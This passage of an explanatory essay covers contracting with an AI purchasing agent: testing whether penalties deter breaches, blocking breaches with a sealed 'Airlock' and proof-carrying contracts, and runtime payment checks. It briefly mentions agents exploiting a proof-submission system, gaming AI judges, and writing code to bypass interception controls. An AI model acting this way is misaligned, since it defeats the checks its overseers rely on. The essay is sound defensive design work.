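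|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | None |
| B | None, but a note of the same length about invoices | None | None |
| C | $870 | 5% | $44 |
| D | $870 | 25% | $218 |
| E | $4,350 | 5% | $218 |
| F | $4,350 | 25% | $1,088 |

Version B shows whether the agent reacts to the penalty or just to extra text. D and E have the same expected penalty, so if the agent behaves differently under them, it isn't simply multiplying the penalty's size by its likelihood. Comparing D with F shows the effect of size, and comparing E with F shows the effect of likelihood. If the agent does worse under C than under A, it has the same weakness as Gemini. The firm should also repeat D with a sentence saying the firm itself would bear the loss, to find out whether it matters who pays.

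The firm needs about 200 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall in faithful execution from 90 to 80 per cent. For all six versions, that would cost $6,000 with the agency's cheap model, at $5 a run, and $126,000 with the better model, at $105 a run. That is far too much for one order of laptops, though an insurer or a marketplace could justify it. A single firm could reduce the cost by limiting each run to the moment when the seller asks for the date.

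The firm should score the runs as it would real purchases, counting failed deals and refusals as well as breaches. It should record the agent's stated reasons separately and leave them out of the score, because an agent may cite the penalty in every run and still leak just as often, or leak without mentioning the rule. If mentioning the penalty makes leaks more common, the agency should keep it out of the instructions but can leave the contract clause unchanged.

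Testing the agency's own response takes longer. A marketplace could apply the penalty clause to half of its agencies, chosen at random, and compare how often the two groups' agents leak in hidden trials over the next six months. Each trial needs new wording and products, or the agencies will tune their agents to the test. The marketplace should also count how often each group blames the seller, the model's developer or the client, since proven breaches could fall just because the agencies have found better excuses.

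## Blocking a breach instead of penalising it

Some breaches cannot be prevented by any penalty, but the firm can still block them by having a program refuse the action or by withholding something the agent needs to carry it out.

### Three reasons to block

Suppose a fraudster posing as the seller emails new bank details, and the agent sends $92,000 to the wrong account. To decide whether a penalty is enough, the firm should ask whether the bank could reverse such a payment and, if not, who could cover the loss. If the bank couldn't reverse it and the agency and its insurer could together pay only $20,000, the firm would lose $72,000 whatever the contract said.

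Closer monitoring doesn't help with a payment that nobody can reverse. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an irreversible action as instantaneous, so monitoring detects it only after it has happened, when even an immediate response is too late. The model assumes that the chance of the action depends only on what the agent is able to do, which seems reasonable for a bank transfer. The firm can instead block the agent from paying new accounts, or impose a waiting period before any money leaves.

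A penalty also fails if reviewers can't tell a breach from faithful work. The firm can test this by planting hints about the delivery date in half of a set of transcripts. If reviewers report 6 per cent of the transcripts with hints and 4 per cent of the others, the firm would have to read every transcript and charge $10,000 to deter the $200 leak, and if the two rates are equal, no penalty works. A filter on the agent's messages would probably miss the same hints, so the firm should keep the date from the agent. The agent can ask each seller for its earliest delivery date and send it to a program at the firm that answers only "acceptable" or "too late". With enough answers, the agent could still work out roughly what the deadline is.

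The third reason is that nobody responds to the penalty. Some models ignore penalties in their instructions, but the agency might still fix the software. To find out, the firm can enforce a penalty once and then repeat its trial on the agency's next version. If the agent broke the ceiling in 20 of 200 runs before the penalty and in about 20 of 200 after it, the penalty probably changed very little.

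*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives four conditions for enforcing a rule by blocking: a program can detect the event before it happens, the rule gives a definite answer, the business can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. A ban on payments to new accounts meets all four, but a ban on hints fails the second because what counts as a hint is a matter of judgement.

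### Proof-carrying contracts

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a general way to block breaches. The agent has to prove that an action keeps the contract before the action can run:

1. The parties write a contract in a formal language. It states the clauses that must hold at every instant, the tools that the agent may use, a model of what each tool could do, and what the agent can see. It can also name a goal that releases the payment.
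2. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed environment that holds the money and passwords. The agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to run a tool. Both parties can verify the Airlock's software before they sign.
3. For each request, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove.
4. The agent, or another program working for it, writes the proof.
5. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the Airlock runs the tool. If not, nothing happens, and the agent can correct the proof or try a different action.

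Write *v* for what the agent can see, C(s) for the statement that state *s* satisfies the clauses, and D(s, s′) for the statement that the tool's model allows the call to lead from *s* to *s′*. Leaving delays aside, the agent has to prove that for every *s* that matches *v* and satisfies C(s),

∃s′ D(s, s′) and ∀s′ [D(s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)].

The first part means that the model covers the call. The second means that every possible result satisfies the clauses, including any state that occurs while the tool is running. Conditions can change while the agent works on the proof, so the proof must also cover a limited number of the Airlock's own routine steps during that time.

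The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved, because an agent could otherwise prove something easier. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited notation changes in a proof-submission system. The agent has to find the proof, which can be very hard, but checking it is mechanical, so nobody has to trust the agent.

The main theorem guarantees that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. It assumes that the checker is sound, that the Airlock works as designed and starts the contract in a compliant state, and that the agent can't act outside it. Three further assumptions connect the proofs to the world:

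- **Coverage:** each tool's model includes everything that could happen while the tool runs, including changes that other people make.
- **Fidelity:** the contract's records remain a correct description of the world.
- **Adequacy:** keeping the clauses is enough to give the parties the protection they wanted.

### The $950 ceiling

Let *n* be the number of laptops in an order and *r* the most that the seller may charge for it, fees included. The clause is *r* ≤ 950*n*. If the agent asks to pay up to $93,000 for 100 laptops, it has to prove that 93,000 ≤ 95,000, which standard software can do automatically. The Airlock writes $93,000 in its ledger before asking a payment provider for a single-use card with that limit, because the seller could charge the card before the provider's reply arrives. At $970 a laptop, the agent would have to prove that 97,000 ≤ 95,000, which is false, so it never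 gets a card.

Write *u* for the card's limit and *a* for what the seller actually charges. The firm is safe because

a ≤ u ≤ r ≤ 950n.

The first step depends on the payment provider, and the second depends on only the Airlock being able to issue cards. If the provider allows charges up to 2 per cent over the limit, the ledger has to include that margin, and the highest safe limit for 100 laptops falls to about $93,137.

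This protects the payment but not the delivery. If the seller charges $93,000 and ships only 90 laptops, the firm has paid $1,033 for each. The firm could prevent this by releasing the money only after delivery. The agent might also agree to $970 per laptop in a message, and the seller could then claim $97,000 under the rules on apparent authority, even though no card would pay it. The agent therefore has to send its acceptances through the Airlock too, on a form that states the price and quantity, and the firm should tell sellers that only the form is binding.

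An ordinary filter could enforce this clause just as well, since it only has to compare two numbers. Proofs are more useful where a simple rule would refuse safe actions. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a three-night trip with a budget of €2,000. A limit of €600 a night keeps the trip within budget, but it rules out a first night at €900 followed by two at €500. With a proof for each booking, the agent can choose that plan.

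### Bargaining in good faith

No formula defines good faith, so there is no formal statement for the agent to prove. The firm can turn part of the duty into a precise clause, such as one that lets the agent mention a rival's quote only if the quote is in the Airlock's records. That would stop the agent from inventing offers, but not from stalling or using true statements to mislead the seller.

For such judgements, the parties can appoint what the paper calls an expert. The expert could be a person or a language model with a fixed prompt, and its verdict counts as the truth under the contract. For example, an offer might need a rating of at least 7 out of 10 for honesty before the agent can send it. The Airlock records each rating, so asking again about the same message gives the same answer.

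The proof then shows only that the expert gave a 7. An agent could learn to write misleading messages that score well, and AI judges can make the same errors here as in other uses. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on borderline and hostile examples before signing. For the laptop purchase, I would rely on a reviewer and a penalty to enforce most of the good-faith requirement.

The definitions and proofs have passed a computer check, but the paper leaves practical evaluation to later work. Nobody yet knows how often agents would find the proofs in time, or how much it would cost to write the contracts.

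### Checking at the moment of payment

A correct approval can go out of date before anyone acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000. It approves one for $4,800, and a new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200, which needs a senior manager's approval. If the payment relies on the first approval, nobody with the right authority has agreed to it.

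Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, design a contract to prevent this. When the bank commits a payment, it checks three things against its current records:

- The agent still has authority, and any approval applies to this version of the request.
- The payment and all earlier ones stay within a shared cap.
- The bank's sources of cover, such as insurance, could pay for the losses from this payment and all earlier ones in every scenario it has listed.

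The bank checks a payment, books it and its possible losses, and records the decision in a single step, so that nothing can come between the check and the booking. Otherwise, two payments of 40 could each pass a check against a cap of 70 and together exceed it by 10.

The third check has to match each source of cover to the losses it can pay for. Suppose the laptop firm faces a possible delivery loss of $2,000 and a possible fraud loss of $4,000. It has a $4,000 policy that covers only delivery and a $2,000 deposit that covers anything. The losses and the cover both total $6,000, but $2,000 of the fraud loss would be uncovered.

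Kurz and colleagues prove that every payment the bank commits is currently authorised and recorded, that the total never exceeds the cap, and that the bank can still cover the losses. The proof assumes that every payment passes through the check, that the bank processes payments and revocations of authority in a single order, and that the cap, the possible losses and the cover stay fixed.

The team compared the contract with shortcuts in constructed cases. In 123 of 144 sequences of events, the payment should have been blocked. A program that relied on earlier information released 23 of those payments, and the full contract released none. In a test of 576 combinations, a program that pooled all the cover accepted 69 in which the bank could not have paid for the losses.

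In a further test with 624 sequences of competing payments, the contract's decisions were all correct, but 56 sequences ended above the cap because the cap fell after the bank had committed the money. The tests used fixed rules and no language model, so they show that the logic works but don't show that an agent would behave well around it. The guarantee also covers a payment only until the bank commits it in its own books. If the laptop firm withdraws the agent's authority after that but before the money leaves, a separate rule is needed for whether to stop the transfer.

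### What blocking costs

A block can prevent a good decision. Suppose a seller offers the laptops at $955 with a warranty that the firm values at $60 each. The firm would gain $5,500 compared with paying $950 without the warranty, but the block stops the purchase. Under a penalty, the agency could buy the laptops and defend the decision afterwards. The firm can let the agent ask for an exception, but somebody then has to be available to answer.

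Blocking also causes delays. A two-day hold could ruin a purchase that has to arrive in three days. A bank that held every payment would never release one by mistake, but its customers wouldn't get their money. Kurz and colleagues therefore assign each held payment to a named role with a deadline for review. If the deadline passes, the case goes to somebody more senior, and the payment stays on hold. For similar reasons, Ciliberto and colleagues want any test of their system to count completed tasks and refused actions as well as breaches.

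Finally, the agent can satisfy a rule that doesn't capture what the parties meant. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a program could look for such absurd but permitted results and show them to the parties before they sign. A related problem arose in the bank study when the researchers reversed one priority in the agent's instructions. The agent's choice of how to handle the request changed in 96 of 576 cases. As in the wealth-management simulation, it followed the faulty instructions exactly each time.

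### Using a block and a penalty together

The laptop firm can block the breaches that a program can recognise and keep penalties for the rest:

| Clause | Block | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at most $950 a laptop | The Airlock refuses higher acceptances and payments | For getting round the Airlock |
| Pay only the seller's verified account | The Airlock refuses other accounts | For verifying an account carelessly |
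| Keep the delivery date secret | The firm withholds the date | For obtaining the date and passing it on |
| Make no false claims to sellers | The Airlock refuses quotes that aren't in its records | For other false claims that a reviewer confirms |
| Take no money from sellers | None, because the payment happens elsewhere | For any secret payment |

A block can also make a penalty affordable. With a ceiling of $950, the seller could offer the agency up to $7,200 on top of its lost commission, and the firm needed a penalty of $31,300 to outweigh that offer. If the firm blocks every price above $900, the seller can gain at most $3,000 by raising the price from $870. Replacing the agency's lost commission would take $300 of that, leaving $2,700 to offer on top, so the penalty needed falls to about $11,700. However, the firm loses any deal with a seller who won't accept $900.

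Blocking also improves the evidence for penalties. As *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out, a program that intercepts an action can write a signed and dated record whether or not it allows the action. These records are more reliable for identifying the agent that acted than for identifying whoever gave the order further up the chain. The firm shouldn't penalise every refused request, because an agent may reasonably learn from a refusal and try something else.

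Penalties can also support the assumptions that a block relies on. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails. For example, the payment provider could owe a refund if it lets a charge exceed the card's limit.

### Agents more capable than their principals

All of this assumes that somebody can enforce the contract. A 2020 review of what principal-agent theory implies for AI risk found that most of the theory does the same, usually by assuming that a court will enforce whatever the parties sign. This assumption becomes doubtful if an AI system is too powerful for people and their institutions to punish.

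The review also found very few models in which the agent is more capable than the principal. A long search, including asking specialists in contract theory, found two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to do harm in ways nobody foresaw. The review concluded that existing theory provides little evidence either way about such cases.

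Defenders of the theory reply that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, yet economists still find the models useful. They say anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to show why. The review's answer was that we would learn little from a model in which the agent takes a harmful action the principal hadn't foreseen, because the conclusion would follow almost directly from the assumptions.

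Another reply, from the review itself, is that people would stop using AI agents if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. This is plausible for the laptop firm, which would notice if its purchases kept going wrong. It is less convincing when the failures are hard to see or come too late to correct.

Others treat the contract as a metaphor for the goals developers give a system, so no court has to enforce it. But developers would then have to be sure that training had produced the goals they intended.

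*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) makes technical control part of the contract by letting the principal set the agent's access to tools, communication channels and computing power alongside its incentives. This partly answers the objection about courts, because blocking an action can work even when no one can punish the agent.

Blocking a breach doesn't remove the problem of a more capable agent. An agent that understands the system better than its builders is the one most likely to find a gap in it. The review noted that economic models of restricted agents assume that the restrictions hold. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent able to write and run code could bypass the program meant to intercept its actions. The proof-carrying approach has an advantage here because its clauses describe what must remain true, so nobody has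 to list every harmful action in advance. But the tools' models still have to cover everything that could happen, and the agent must have no way to act outside the Airlock.
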